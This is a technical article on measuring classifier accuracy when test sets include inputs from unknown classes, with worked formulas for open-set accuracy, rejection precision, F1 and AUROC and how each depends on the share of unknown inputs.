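# Measuring classifier accuracy when some test inputs belong to no known class

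## Why does accuracy on known classes say little about use in the open world?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one class on a fixed list. The classes on the list are the known classes, and inputs that belong to them are known inputs. A classifier learns from labelled examples, and its developers evaluate it on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training. Accuracy is the fraction of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. The usual test set contains only known inputs. A classifier's closed-set accuracy, A, is the fraction of known inputs that it labels correctly when it must always answer.

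A classifier in use may receive inputs that belong to none of its known classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. A selfie is an unknown input because it belongs to a class the classifier never learned to name. Random noise is also an unknown input, since it belongs to no class at all. Testing only on known inputs relies on the closed-world assumption that test inputs are independent draws from the same distribution that produced the training data. If that assumption holds, accuracy on known classes is a good estimate of how often the classifier will be right. When users upload selfies, this accuracy describes only some of the inputs, and it can't be extended to the rest because of the way a classifier produces its answers.

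### Softmax and the forced answer

Most neural-network classifiers end in the same step. For an input x the network computes one number per known class, the logit v, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(class i | x) = exp(vᵢ) / Σₖ exp(vₖ)

The softmax denominator sums over the known classes only, so their probabilities always add up to one. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier is given a picture of a car and produces logits of 1 for cat and −2 for dog. The exponentials are 2.718 and 0.135, so the classifier reports "cat" with a probability of 0.95. Logits of −9 and −12 would give the same result, because both exponentials shrink by a common factor that cancels. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a car that matches neither class may still be labelled "cat" with high probability, even when both logits are low. The classifier also can't express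 ignorance by making every probability small, because with K classes the largest is at least 1/K, which is one half for two classes. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) attributed the confident labels that networks gave to images no human would find meaningful to this forced choice among known classes.

Training gives no reason to expect that cars will reliably produce small gaps between the logits, which would make the forced answer less harmful. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier learns the features that tell its own classes apart, so an airplane that shares some of the features separating cats from dogs will get a confident label. They trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network's internal representations of dogs largely overlapped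 with those of cats, because training had not required it to learn what distinguishes the two. A detector that measured distance from the training data in that internal space reached an AUROC of 0.537. (AUROC is the probability that a random known input gets a higher confidence score than a random unknown one, so 0.5 is chance.)

### Fog, new classes and static

A classifier need not refuse to answer every time an input differs from its training data. A photograph of a cat in fog may look unlike anything in the training set, yet "cat" is still the right label. This is called covariate shift, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the conditional distribution of labels unchanged. Blurred photographs and cartoons of cats are other examples. A car shown to a classifier with no class for cars is a case of semantic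 shift, the appearance of a class absent from training, and none of the classifier's labels is right for it. Pure static has no right label either, although it doesn't belong to a new class. Xia and Bouganis tested image classifiers on a set of similar inputs in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022), using square images with randomly generated resolution, contrast and pixel values.

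(The word "noise" causes some trouble here. Grain laid over a photograph of a cat leaves a known input; an image that consists only of grain is an unknown one.)

A classifier rejects an input when it answers "unknown" instead of naming a class. This is the only correct response to the car and the static, since any class name would be wrong, but rejecting the foggy cat loses an answer that could have been right. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues make this point in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (2024), using their own system, which had to recognise objects in snow and fog. Those conditions lay outside the training distribution, yet rejecting the inputs would still have been a mistake.

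The common label "out-of-distribution" is ambiguous. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers reserve it for entirely new classes, while others also apply it to changes of style or domain. The choice of definition can determine whether a result counts as a failure. Li, Lu and colleagues tested a language model with 96.3 percent accuracy on Multi-NLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. A confidence cut-off that accepted 95 percent of those pairs also accepted more than 95 percent of the pairs from another collection, SNLI. The cut-off almost completely failed to detect the change of source, but SNLI uses the same three labels, so its pairs are known inputs under new conditions and a classifier ought to accept them. It is harder to justify accepting 92 percent or more of the pairs from QNLI, a collection built from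 questions and candidate answers.

Yang and colleagues mention exceptions in medical imaging and privacy-sensitive uses, where designers may want a model to refuse any input that deviates from its training data, including foggy images. A designer who wants this has to count foggy images as unknown in every score.

### Counting with a rejection threshold

A classifier that can reject inputs needs a confidence score and a cut-off, called the rejection threshold θ. The simplest score is the largest softmax probability. If the score is at least θ, the classifier accepts the input and assigns it a class; otherwise it outputs "unknown". Choosing θ is a separate problem, so we assume for now that it has already been chosen.

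Take a mixed test set, one that contains both kinds of input, with 100 known and 50 unknown. Let the closed-set accuracy be 0.90, so that a classifier without a threshold would get 90 of the 100 known inputs right and all 50 unknown ones wrong. With the threshold in place, the counts might be these:

| | Accepted, right label | Accepted, wrong label | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known inputs | 80 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
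| Unknown inputs | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 |

From them come the basic rates.

| Rate | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classification rate (CCR) | known inputs both accepted and labelled correctly | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| Known acceptance rate (TPR) | known inputs accepted, whether or not the label is right | 84/100 = 0.84 |
| Unknown rejection rate (URR) | unknown inputs rejected | 30/50 = 0.60 |
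| False positive rate (FPR) | unknown inputs accepted, 1 − URR | 20/50 = 0.40 |
| Open-set accuracy (OSA) | all inputs handled correctly | 110/150 = 0.73 |

If π is the fraction of inputs that are unknown (here one third), then OSA = (1 − π)·CCR + π·URR. Cruz and colleagues, who define the score this way, observe that it is ordinary accuracy with "unknown" added as one more class.

The classifier gave 90 of the known inputs the right top label and accepted 80 of those, so 10 of the 16 rejected known inputs had the right label and 6 had a wrong one. OSA counts all 16 as failures. Xia and Bouganis see no harm in rejecting the 6, because the system would have mislabelled them. Whether those 6 count as failures can reverse a ranking of methods. Their experiment compared the largest softmax probability with another score, the energy, on a network trained to recognise 200 image classes, using plant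 and animal photographs as unknown inputs. Energy separated known from unknown inputs better, but mainly because it gave misclassified known inputs scores closer to those of correctly classified ones. It was the worse score for rejecting all wrong answers, whether the input was known or unknown.

Closed-set accuracy is an upper bound on CCR, since an input with the wrong top label cannot count as correct at any threshold, but it sets no lower bound on URR. Closed-set accuracy depends only on which class scores highest within each input, whereas rejection depends on how top scores compare across inputs. Cruz and colleagues ran one fixed network on 10,000 known and 50,000 unknown images and changed only the confidence score, with thresholds set beforehand on separate data. Open-set accuracy was 66.2 percent with the largest raw logit, 74.0 percent with the largest softmax probability, and 81.8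 percent with their own normalised score. All three methods take the label from the class with the largest logit, so closed-set accuracy was the same throughout.

Any method that rejects inputs with low confidence scores assumes that unknown inputs will receive them. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* distinguishes uncertain inputs from unknown ones, and more recent measurements by Li, Lu and colleagues show that known inputs can receive low confidence and unknown inputs high confidence. ImageNet photographs of known classes that contained several objects received such low confidence that the scores barely separated them from images of new classes (an AUROC of around 0.6). Pictures of striped textures, which were unknown, received confidence as high as known inputs did. Across 14 image models, thresholds on logit-based scores that accepted 95 percent of known inputs also accepted, on average,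 more than 60 percent of unknown ones.

Closed-set accuracy does not measure how often a food classifier will label a selfie as lasagne or some other food. It is still relevant to open-set performance. Vaze and co-workers argued that a good closed-set classifier suffices for the open-set task, and Cruz and colleagues accept that it is an important place to start.

### The stream of inputs in deployment

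The standard model of what a deployed classifier receives is a mixture of two distributions:

p(x) = (1 − π)·p_known(x) + π·p_unknown(x)

Each input is unknown with probability π and otherwise comes from the distribution of known inputs. CCR measures performance on known inputs and URR measures performance on unknown ones, so combining them requires π. An operator has less control over π than over CCR or URR. Xia and Bouganis describe it as outside the practitioner's control, and Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, treat it as not known in advance.

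The model simplifies the open world by treating p_known as the same in use as in the test, which leaves out changes like the fog. It also treats p_unknown as a single distribution, although next month's unknown inputs may be nothing like this month's.

The notation in these papers is easy to misread because some use α and others π, and either letter may stand for the known or the unknown share. Choi and colleagues, Xia and Bouganis, and Cruz and colleagues all use α for the known share, which is 1 − π in the formula above. Xia and Bouganis use π for the softmax output. Cruz and colleagues also allow α to be a weight for how much known inputs matter in an application, in which case it need not match any share in the data. Choi and colleagues use "unknown" for known-class inputs that the model gets wrong when they discuss classifiers that abstain on hard inputs.

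The choice of positive class matters as much. The rates above treat known inputs as positive, as does *Taking Class Imbalance Into Account in Open Set Recognition Evaluation* (Komorniczak and Ksieniewicz, 2024). If a paper instead treats unknown inputs as positive, because they are what a detector is meant to find, "false positive rate" means the fraction of known inputs rejected. In the example, that changes the rate from 0.40 to 0.16 for the same classifier. Yang and colleagues point out that the area under the precision-recall curve, another common summary, can also be computed with either class as positive.

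### From open-set recognition to out-of-distribution detection

The modern statement of the problem dates from 2013, when Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues objected in *Toward Open Set Recognition* that almost all computer vision experiments tested only on classes present in training. In their example, a linear classifier separates dogs from birds and frogs with a plane. It labels everything on the dog side "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training data, so a raccoon that falls on that side is labelled "dog" too. They called this danger open space risk and proposed to measure it as the fraction of the space labelled as the class of interest that lies far from the training examples. Open-set recognition then means finding a classifier that keeps both this risk and the ordinary error on training data low. Their solution added a second plane to reduce the dog region, but Komorniczak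 and Ksieniewicz note that the region remained unbounded, so a sufficiently unusual input could still be labelled "dog".

Scheirer and colleagues also introduced a measure called openness, which is often mistaken for the unknown share. It is 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)), where the target classes are those the system has to identify. Openness depends on the number of classes, not on how many inputs each one contributes. Komorniczak and Ksieniewicz cite a popular pairing where the known classes are ten handwritten digits with 7,000 images each, and the unknown classes are over 900 written characters with 20 images each. With 900 unknown classes, the openness is about 85 percent, but the unknown share would be about 20 percent if the test set included every image from both collections.

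Researchers on out-of-distribution detection came to the same problem by studying overconfidence in neural networks. Yang and colleagues date the term to 2017 and say the two fields differ more in practice than in aim. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes, while researchers on out-of-distribution detection treat one whole dataset as known and use others as unknown. Open-set researchers also discourage extra training data, and research on out-of-distribution detection covers a wider range of tasks. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) cross-evaluated methods from both fields in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* and found that performance on one task correlated strongly with performance on the other.

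Cruz and colleagues oppose the merger, arguing that a detector followed by a classifier does not amount to open-set recognition because the detector may reject the foggy cat. That objection no longer applies if "out-of-distribution" means new classes only, but one can still object that someone has to set a threshold and check whether the inputs that pass it are classified correctly. AUROC omits that check because it measures only the separation of known from unknown inputs. Reporting closed-set accuracy beside it does not solve the problem. Komorniczak and Ksieniewicz object that closed-set accuracy scores the classifier on known inputs it rejected as if it had accepted them, which accounts for the whole difference between an A of 0.90 and a CCR of 0.80 in the example above.

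Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) report in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* that most work still evaluates the detection of unknown inputs separately from the prediction of errors on known ones. They trained the same network on images from 100 classes, once with the standard method and once with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into one another. The CutMix version was better at telling the known images from handwritten digits but worse at giving low confidence to its mistakes on known classes.

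## How does accuracy change as the share of unknown inputs rises?

Take first a classifier that cannot reject and so mislabels every unknown input. Among N inputs, πN are unknown and contribute no correct answers. The other (1 − π)N are known, and the classifier labels a fraction A of them correctly. Dividing the number of correct answers by N gives

accuracy = (1 − π)·A

Accuracy falls linearly as π rises, from A when every input is known to zero when none is. A classifier with a closed-set accuracy of 0.90 loses 0.9 percentage points for each percentage point added to the unknown share. The formula depends only on how many inputs are unknown, so a food classifier loses the same accuracy whether they are static, selfies or dishes missing from its list.

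### Traffic signs and other photographs

Bui, Amigo and Marks (2021), in *Generatively Augmented Neural Network Watchdog for Image Classification Networks*, trained a network to classify 43 kinds of German traffic sign and tested it on 12,600 further images of signs. They then tested it again after adding 20,000 images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs of things such as animals and vehicles. Even a perfect sign classifier could have labelled only 12,600 of the 32,600 images correctly, or 38.7 percent. The paper rounds the mix to one third signs and two thirds other images, and reports that accuracy and precision fell to approximately 33 percent, "as expected".

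The gap between 38.7 and 33 percent is hard to interpret. If 33 percent is an exact measurement, dividing it by 0.387 gives a closed-set accuracy of about 0.85. If it is only the rounded share of signs, closed-set accuracy could be close to 1. The equal fall in precision adds no information, at least if precision pools all the classes, because a classifier that accepts every input has the same precision as accuracy.

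"As expected" is the right comment, because anyone who knew the mix and the closed-set accuracy could have calculated the result without running the test. Accuracy dropped because 61 percent of the test images were not traffic signs. We can't tell from the drop whether the network called a photograph of a frog a speed limit sign with a confidence of 0.05 or 0.99, so we can't tell whether a threshold could have caught the mistake. Replacing the photographs with static would have left accuracy unchanged. Adding 40,000 photographs instead of 20,000 would have lowered the maximum possible accuracy to 24 percent with the same network.

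The share of unknown inputs also determines how much a remedy can appear to improve accuracy. Bui and colleagues tested a filter, called a watchdog, that discards images unlike the training signs before they reach the classifier. On their test set, a perfect sign classifier has an accuracy of 38.7 percent without the watchdog, so a perfect watchdog could add 61 points. If they had mixed in 2,000 photographs, the classifier's accuracy would have been 86 percent without the watchdog, which could then have added only 14 points.

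Bui and Marks (2021), in *Symbiotic Hybrid Neural Network Watchdog For Outlier Detection*, tested networks trained on handwritten digits with 10,000 images of digits and 10,000 of clothing. Their ordinary classifier labelled 98.81 percent of the digits correctly, so its accuracy on the equal mix must be 49.4 percent, since every clothing image counts as an error. Variants that shared layers with the outlier detector had closed-set accuracies from 97.88 to 98.83 percent. That spread of 0.95 points halves on the mix, because the factor (1 − π) scales the differences between classifiers along with their accuracies. Unknown inputs therefore make classifiers without rejection harder to tell apart, but they can't change their order.

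### Open-set accuracy and a change of ranking

Once a classifier can reject, the order can change. Open-set accuracy, (1 − π)·CCR + π·URR, rearranges to

OSA = CCR + π·(URR − CCR)

Open-set accuracy is again a straight line in π, running from CCR when every input is known to URR when every input is unknown. Its slope is URR − CCR, so the line is flat when the two rates are equal. The classifier with the 150 test inputs in the previous section had a CCR of 0.80 and a URR of 0.60, so its open-set accuracy falls by two percentage points for every ten-point increase in the unknown share. If its URR had been 0.95, its accuracy would have risen with π because the test set would have held more of the inputs it handles well, even though the classifier itself had not improved.

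Suppose an operator has to choose between two systems. The lenient one has a CCR of 0.92 and a URR of 0.40. The strict one has a CCR of 0.80 and a URR of 0.85.

| Unknown share π | OSA, lenient system | OSA, strict system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.894 | 0.803 |
| 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.660 | 0.825 |

The tie comes from setting the two lines equal. For every 100 known inputs the strict system loses 12 correct labels, and for every 100 unknown inputs it gains 45 correct rejections. The losses and gains balance when

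π / (1 − π) = 0.12 / 0.45

which gives π = 0.21. Below that share the lenient system has the higher score, and above it the strict one does. A crossing needs this kind of trade. If one system has both the higher CCR and the higher URR, it leads at every share.

A test set with one fixed mix of known and unknown inputs shows which system is more accurate on only one side of the crossing. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) used open-set accuracy as its main measure, with thresholds set in advance on separate data. Its test sets each combined 10,000 known images with between about 5,100 and 10,000 unknown ones, so the unknown share ranged from roughly 0.34 to 0.50. The strict system would be more accurate than the lenient one on all of those test sets. But if an operator bought the strict system on that evidence and only 5 percent of their inputs were unknown, it would get about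 nine more inputs wrong in every hundred than the lenient one.

How much this matters depends on how well the operator knows π. Cruz and colleagues assume that an engineer usually has a rough estimate of how many known and unknown inputs a system will receive. *SCOD* (2024), a theoretical paper on classifiers that reject both unknown inputs and likely mistakes, describes the share as "unknown and often non-stationary in practice", and its target for the classifier doesn't include π. A rough estimate is enough to choose between the two systems above if it is well away from 0.21. An operator who knows only that π is between 0.10 and 0.40 can't choose between them on open-set accuracy.

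At the tie, the two systems have the same score but behave very differently. The lenient system accepts 60 of every 100 unknown inputs, and the strict one accepts 15. Dhamija, Günther and Boult raised this kind of problem in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018), objecting that a weighted accuracy does not give the number of unknown inputs mistaken for a known class. *SmoothOperator* (2026) leaves out open-set accuracy at a preset threshold because setting the threshold requires an extra set of unknown images, often from a different dataset.

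### Accepting everything and rejecting everything

Any open-set accuracy is worth comparing with the scores of two systems that need no detector. A system that accepts every input has a CCR of A and a URR of zero, so it scores (1 − π)·A, as in the traffic-sign test. A system that labels every input "unknown" has a CCR of zero and a URR of 1, so it scores π.

Consider a system with a TPR of 0.95, a CCR of 0.90 and a URR of 0.70, and let its closed-set accuracy be 0.92. Its threshold costs it correct labels on 2 percent of known inputs and saves it from wrong labels on 70 percent of unknown ones. It beats accepting everything when

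π / (1 − π) > (A − CCR) / URR = 0.02 / 0.70

that is, when π is above 0.028. It beats rejecting everything when

π / (1 − π) < CCR / (1 − URR) = 0.90 / 0.30

that is, when π is below 0.75. At an unknown share of 1 percent the threshold does slightly more harm than good by this measure, with an open-set accuracy of 0.898 against 0.911 for accepting everything. At 90 percent the system scores 0.72, and a program that never looks at its input scores 0.90.

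Published open-set accuracies are sometimes lower than the score for rejecting every input. In the test described earlier, Cruz and colleagues tried five confidence scores on each of two networks, and the best of the ten results was 81.8 percent. Rejecting everything would have scored 83.3 percent, because 50,000 of the 60,000 images were unknown. A reader who sees only the 81.8 percent figure would probably not realize this. The comparison between confidence scores is still informative, since the best of them labelled many known images correctly and rejecting everything labels none.

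The unknown images in that test may not all have been unknown. They came from a collection called 21K-P, which Cruz and colleagues stated had no overlap with the known classes. Rabinowitz and colleagues, several of them the same people, later cited checks by Bitterwolf and co-workers and warned that the overlap exceeds 40 percent. If 40 percent of the 50,000 images showed known classes, the true unknown share would be 0.50 instead of 0.83, and rejecting everything would be right only half the time. Some of the labels counted as failures to reject would also have been correct.

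In a further experiment by Cruz and colleagues, real systems seem to change rank, as in the lenient and strict example. They lowered the weight on known inputs in steps from 0.67 to 0.17 and chose a new threshold at each step. At a weight of 0.29, the largest softmax probability had an average open-set accuracy of 0.73 across the test sets, compared with 0.66 for NNGuide, a score that compares an input's internal features with stored training examples. At a weight of 0.20, both averages had fallen, but NNGuide now led by 0.62 to 0.53.

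The 0.53 is suspicious because it equals the mean unknown share of the seven test sets in the main experiments, and its standard deviation of 0.16 also matches. The same two figures appear for three of the five confidence scores at both of the lowest weights. The most likely explanation is that, with so little weight on known inputs, the best threshold for these three scores rejected everything, and the table records the result on the actual mix. In that case, NNGuide overtook a method that rejected every input, which is a smaller achievement than overtaking a working detector.

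Using a threshold can also give lower accuracy than accepting every input. On ResNet-50, an older image network, Rabinowitz and colleagues found an open-set accuracy of 0.445 for NNGuide when the unknown images came from NINCO, a set of 5,879 pictures individually checked for known objects. In another of their tests, the same network's CCR averaged 0.773 over the full range of false positive rates. CCR can never exceed closed-set accuracy, A, so A must be at least 0.773. Known images made up 63 percent of the NINCO test set, so accepting every image would have scored at least 0.487.

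Each threshold gives a straight line of open-set accuracy against π. If an operator knew π exactly and could pick the best threshold for it, the attainable accuracy would be the highest of these lines at that π. Plotted against π, this maximum is a convex curve that starts at A, on the accept-everything line, when no inputs are unknown, sags in between, and reaches 1 when every input is unknown. Near either end, accepting or rejecting everything already scores well, so a good detector can improve accuracy most in the middle.

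### How far to trust a label or a rejection

Open-set accuracy averages over all inputs. Users who receive a label need selective accuracy, the chance that the label is right. People who review rejected inputs need rejection precision, the share of those inputs that are unknown. Both can be calculated from the rates with Bayes' rule, which here amounts to counting inputs.

Accepted inputs are of two kinds. Known ones make up a fraction (1 − π)·TPR of the whole stream, and unknown ones make up π·(1 − URR). Only the fraction (1 − π)·CCR has the right label, so

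selective accuracy = (1 − π)·CCR / [(1 − π)·TPR + π·(1 − URR)]

Rejected inputs consist of unknown ones, a fraction π·URR of the stream, and known ones, a fraction (1 − π)·(1 − TPR), so

rejection precision = π·URR / [π·URR + (1 − π)·(1 − TPR)]

Xia and Bouganis use selective risk, which is the average loss over accepted inputs, including unknown ones. If every wrong label has a loss of 1 and every right one has a loss of 0, selective risk equals one minus selective accuracy.

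For the system with a TPR of 0.95, a CCR of 0.90 and a URR of 0.70, the formulas give these values:

| Unknown share π | Open-set accuracy | Selective accuracy | Rejection precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

Every row describes the same system. When 5 percent of inputs are unknown, a user can trust the labels it assigns about as far as the closed-set accuracy suggests, but at 90 percent, three in four of those labels are wrong. Open-set accuracy falls only from 0.89 to 0.72 over the same range, because correct rejections make up for much of the loss. Rejection precision rises with the unknown share. On a test set without unknown inputs, selective accuracy would be CCR/TPR, or 0.95, whether the system could reject 70 percent of unknown inputs or none.

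The rejection precision is only 0.12 because known inputs far outnumber unknown ones. Among 10,000 inputs with an unknown share of 1 percent, 100 are unknown and the system rejects 70 of them. It also rejects 5 percent of the 9,900 known inputs, or 495, so only 70 of its 565 rejections are correct. Raising the URR to 1 would increase the precision only to 0.17, while halving the rate at which the system rejects known inputs, from 5 to 2.5 percent, would increase it to 0.22.

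Whether the 495 rejections of known inputs are wasted depends on the purpose of rejection. If closed-set accuracy is 0.92, as before, the classifier labeled 198 of those inputs correctly and 297 incorrectly. Xia and Bouganis would count the 297 as successes, so by their standard 367 of the 565 rejections, or 65 percent, prevented an error. A reviewer searching for new classes still has to look through all 565 inputs to find the 70 unknown ones.

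*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measured the effect of prevalence on precision outside image recognition. The detector scanned stock-index futures prices and flagged an economic announcement when the price moved sharply within two minutes. Official records showed which flagged announcements had taken place. Real announcements correspond to the unknown inputs in rejection precision. Huang and colleagues ran the same detector on three sets of candidate dates with very different proportions of real announcements.

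| Candidate dates | Share with a real announcement | Flagged | Flagged and real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Federal Reserve meetings | 1.00 | 126 | 126 | 1.00 |
| First Fridays of the month | 0.82 | 122 | 111 | 0.91 |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 0.105 | 596 | 109 | 0.18 |

Averaging the detector's results on the first two sets would suggest a precision of 0.955 on the business days. The measured precision was 0.183, close to the 0.177 that Bayes' rule predicted. Every date on the Federal Reserve's calendar had a real announcement, so false alarms were impossible there and the perfect score gave no evidence about how often they occur.

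Low prevalence can also change which of two detectors is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares programs that flag AI-generated images. If 1 percent of the images in a stream were synthetic, a single detector would have a precision of 0.57 and an ensemble of detectors 0.13, because the ensemble raises false alarms 9.4 times as often. The figures imply that the ensemble also catches about 6 percent more of the synthetic images. That gain is useful on a balanced test set, but in the 1 percent stream nearly nine in ten of the ensemble's alerts would be false.

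### The assumption of fixed rates

All of these formulas hold CCR, TPR and URR constant as π changes. This is reasonable for a fixed classifier with a fixed threshold that processes each input separately. Each rate describes only known inputs or only unknown inputs, and adding more unknown inputs of the same kind changes neither the known inputs nor the classifier's response to any single input. This reasoning does not apply to systems that adjust themselves to the incoming stream. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (2026) found that the performance of such systems is highly sensitive to the share of unknown inputs in each batch.

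The line drawn from the old rates applies only if the added unknown inputs are of the same kind as the earlier ones. When the unknown share rises in use, the extra inputs often come from a new source, such as a new group of users, and the URR for that source may be higher or lower than the old average. If it is, the line no longer applies, even though the classifier and its threshold have not changed.

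In the futures data, the detector caught 90 percent of real announcements on the Federal Reserve's calendar but only about two thirds on the other dates. This conflicts with the claim by Huang and colleagues that a detector's rates carry over from one setting to another, though its precision does not. Their predicted precision of 0.177 used the rate measured on the business days themselves. With the 90 percent rate from the Federal Reserve's calendar, Bayes' rule would have predicted 0.23. That is noticeably above the true value of 0.18, but the error is far smaller than that of expecting 0.955.

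## Which scores depend on the unknown share, and which do not?

A score changes with π if any average or ratio in its formula mixes known and unknown inputs. Accuracy and rejection precision changed in the previous section because they count both kinds of input in one denominator. CCR, TPR, URR and FPR don't change, because each covers only one kind of input. Scores that combine these four with constant weights don't change either.

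The system with 100 known and 50 unknown test inputs had a closed-set accuracy of 0.90, a CCR of 0.80, a TPR of 0.84 and a URR of 0.60. Several common scores for it would be:

| Score | π = 0.05 | π = 1/3 | π = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without rejection | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| F1, known inputs as positive | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| F1, unknown inputs as positive | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
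| H-score | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

### F1 and random guesses

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the task is only to separate known from unknown inputs, and known inputs are the positive class, recall is the TPR and precision is the fraction of accepted inputs that are known. Written out,

F1 = 2(1 − π)·TPR / [(1 − π)(1 + TPR) + π·FPR]

Recall doesn't depend on π, so the whole effect of the share comes through precision.

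Early open-set researchers preferred F-scores to accuracy because they expected unknown inputs to far outnumber known ones. Komorniczak and Ksieniewicz tested how F1 behaves when known inputs outnumber unknown ones instead. They randomly labeled inputs "known" or "unknown" in test sets with different numbers of known and unknown classes, repeating this a thousand times for each set. When known inputs dominated, F1 exceeded 80 percent. Balanced accuracy, the mean of TPR and URR, stayed near 50 percent in every set.

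A little algebra explains both results. A program that guesses "known" with probability q accepts a fraction q of the known inputs and the same fraction of the unknown ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore (q + 1 − q)/2, or one half, whatever q and π are. Its precision is 1 − π and its recall is q, so

F1 = 2(1 − π)q / (1 − π + q)

Guessing with a fair coin can't give an F1 above two thirds, even when no inputs are unknown. Komorniczak and Ksieniewicz also tried a guesser that matched its guesses to the true proportions, so it accepted inputs with probability q = 1 − π, where π is the unknown share. Its F1 is 1 − π, which is above 80 percent whenever fewer than a fifth of the inputs are unknown. The high scores on large test sets must come from this guesser. A program that accepts every input has an even higher F1, which is 0.95 when π is 0.10.

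F1 can also depend on the unknown share, π, through the choice of threshold. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) objects that researchers using a multi-class version of F1 sometimes optimise their thresholds on the test set and often report only the maximum score. The threshold that maximises F1 depends on π, so a maximum F1 describes a system tuned to that test set's mix of known and unknown inputs.

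### Areas under precision and risk curves

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall across all thresholds. The area under it depends on the unknown share, π, because precision does. A detector with random scores accepts known and unknown inputs at equal rates, so its precision at every threshold equals the share of the positive class, and so does the area under its curve. At π = 0.01, that area is 0.99 if known inputs are the positive class and 0.01 if unknown inputs are.

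The risk-coverage curve starts from the labels a classifier gives out. Coverage is the fraction of all inputs that it accepts, and risk is one minus selective accuracy. A lower area under the curve is better. If e is the error rate when the classifier accepts everything,

e = 1 − (1 − π)·A

then random scores give an area of e, because thinning the inputs at random leaves the error rate unchanged. Perfect scores, which place every correct answer above every error, still give an area of e + (1 − e)·ln(1 − e), since the errors have to enter as coverage approaches 1. Both limits move with π.

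*The Devil Is in the Wrongly-Classified Samples* (Cen, Luan and colleagues, 2023) reports this area for networks trained on CIFAR-100, with TinyImageNet images as unknown inputs. One network, with a closed-set accuracy of 0.733, had an area of 0.364 using softmax confidence. The reported figures are consistent with a test set containing equal numbers of known and unknown images, for which random scores would give 0.634 and perfect scores 0.266. If only 1 percent of the images were unknown, random scores on the same network would give 0.275, which is lower and so would look better than the 0.364 from softmax confidence on the equal mix.

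The risk-coverage area also depends on closed-set accuracy. In the same experiments, a score called ODIN separated correct answers from errors better than OpenMax, the open-set method of Bendale and Boult, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.853. OpenMax still had the better (lower) risk-coverage area, 0.361 against 0.372. Its network labelled 73.6 percent of known images correctly, compared with 72.1 percent for ODIN's.

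### AUROC and the choice of what to reject

AUROC is also the area under a curve of TPR against FPR. It equals the probability that a random known input and a random unknown one are ranked correctly, with ties counted as half. This probability doesn't depend on how many of each the test set contains, so AUROC doesn't depend on π. Adding unknown inputs makes the estimate more precise without changing its expected value.

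This is no longer true if the detector's task is to reject misclassified known inputs as well. The AUROC values that Cen and colleagues gave for ODIN and OpenMax compare correctly labelled known images with all errors, and the errors are a mixture of unknown images and misclassified known ones. The unknown share determines the proportions of that mixture. Their separate figures for each kind of error make it possible to calculate the combined AUROC at another share:

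| | Softmax confidence | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Correct known against unknown | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Correct known against misclassified known | 0.857 | 0.808 |
| Correct known against all errors, π = 0.50 | 0.849 | 0.867 |
| Correct known against all errors, π = 0.01 | 0.856 | 0.810 |

ODIN leads when known and unknown images are equally common because most of the errors are then unknown images, which it separates well. When only 1 percent of images are unknown, about 96 percent of the errors are misclassified known images, and softmax confidence leads by more than four points. Readers therefore need to check which inputs form the negative class before assuming that a reported AUROC doesn't depend on the unknown share.

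Even in its usual form, AUROC would be the same if the classifier got every label wrong.

FPR at 95 percent TPR is a single point on the curve. The tester sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95 percent of known inputs, then measures the fraction of unknown inputs it also accepts. Neither step involves π. *GHOST* (2025), an open-set recognition paper, uses a version that takes labels into account. It lowers the threshold until CCR reaches 95 percent of closed-set accuracy, A, and reports the FPR there. If A is 0.90, the target CCR is 0.855.

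The "error rate" at 95 percent TPR depends on the unknown share, π, unlike the similarly named FPR at 95 percent TPR. *OpenAUC* (2022), a paper on open-set metrics, reports this error rate and defines it as one minus accuracy over all inputs. In a known-versus-unknown test, that equals 0.05·(1 − π) + π·FPR. With the FPR fixed at 0.40, the error rate rises from 0.07 when 5 percent of inputs are unknown to 0.37 when 90 percent are.

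### Averages with fixed weights

Balanced accuracy gives known and unknown inputs equal weight, regardless of how many there are of each. Youden's index for a known-versus-unknown detector is TPR + URR − 1, which is twice balanced accuracy minus one, so the two measure the same thing on different scales.

The H-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on known inputs and accuracy on unknown ones. If rejected known inputs count as errors, it is

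H = 2·CCR·URR / (CCR + URR)

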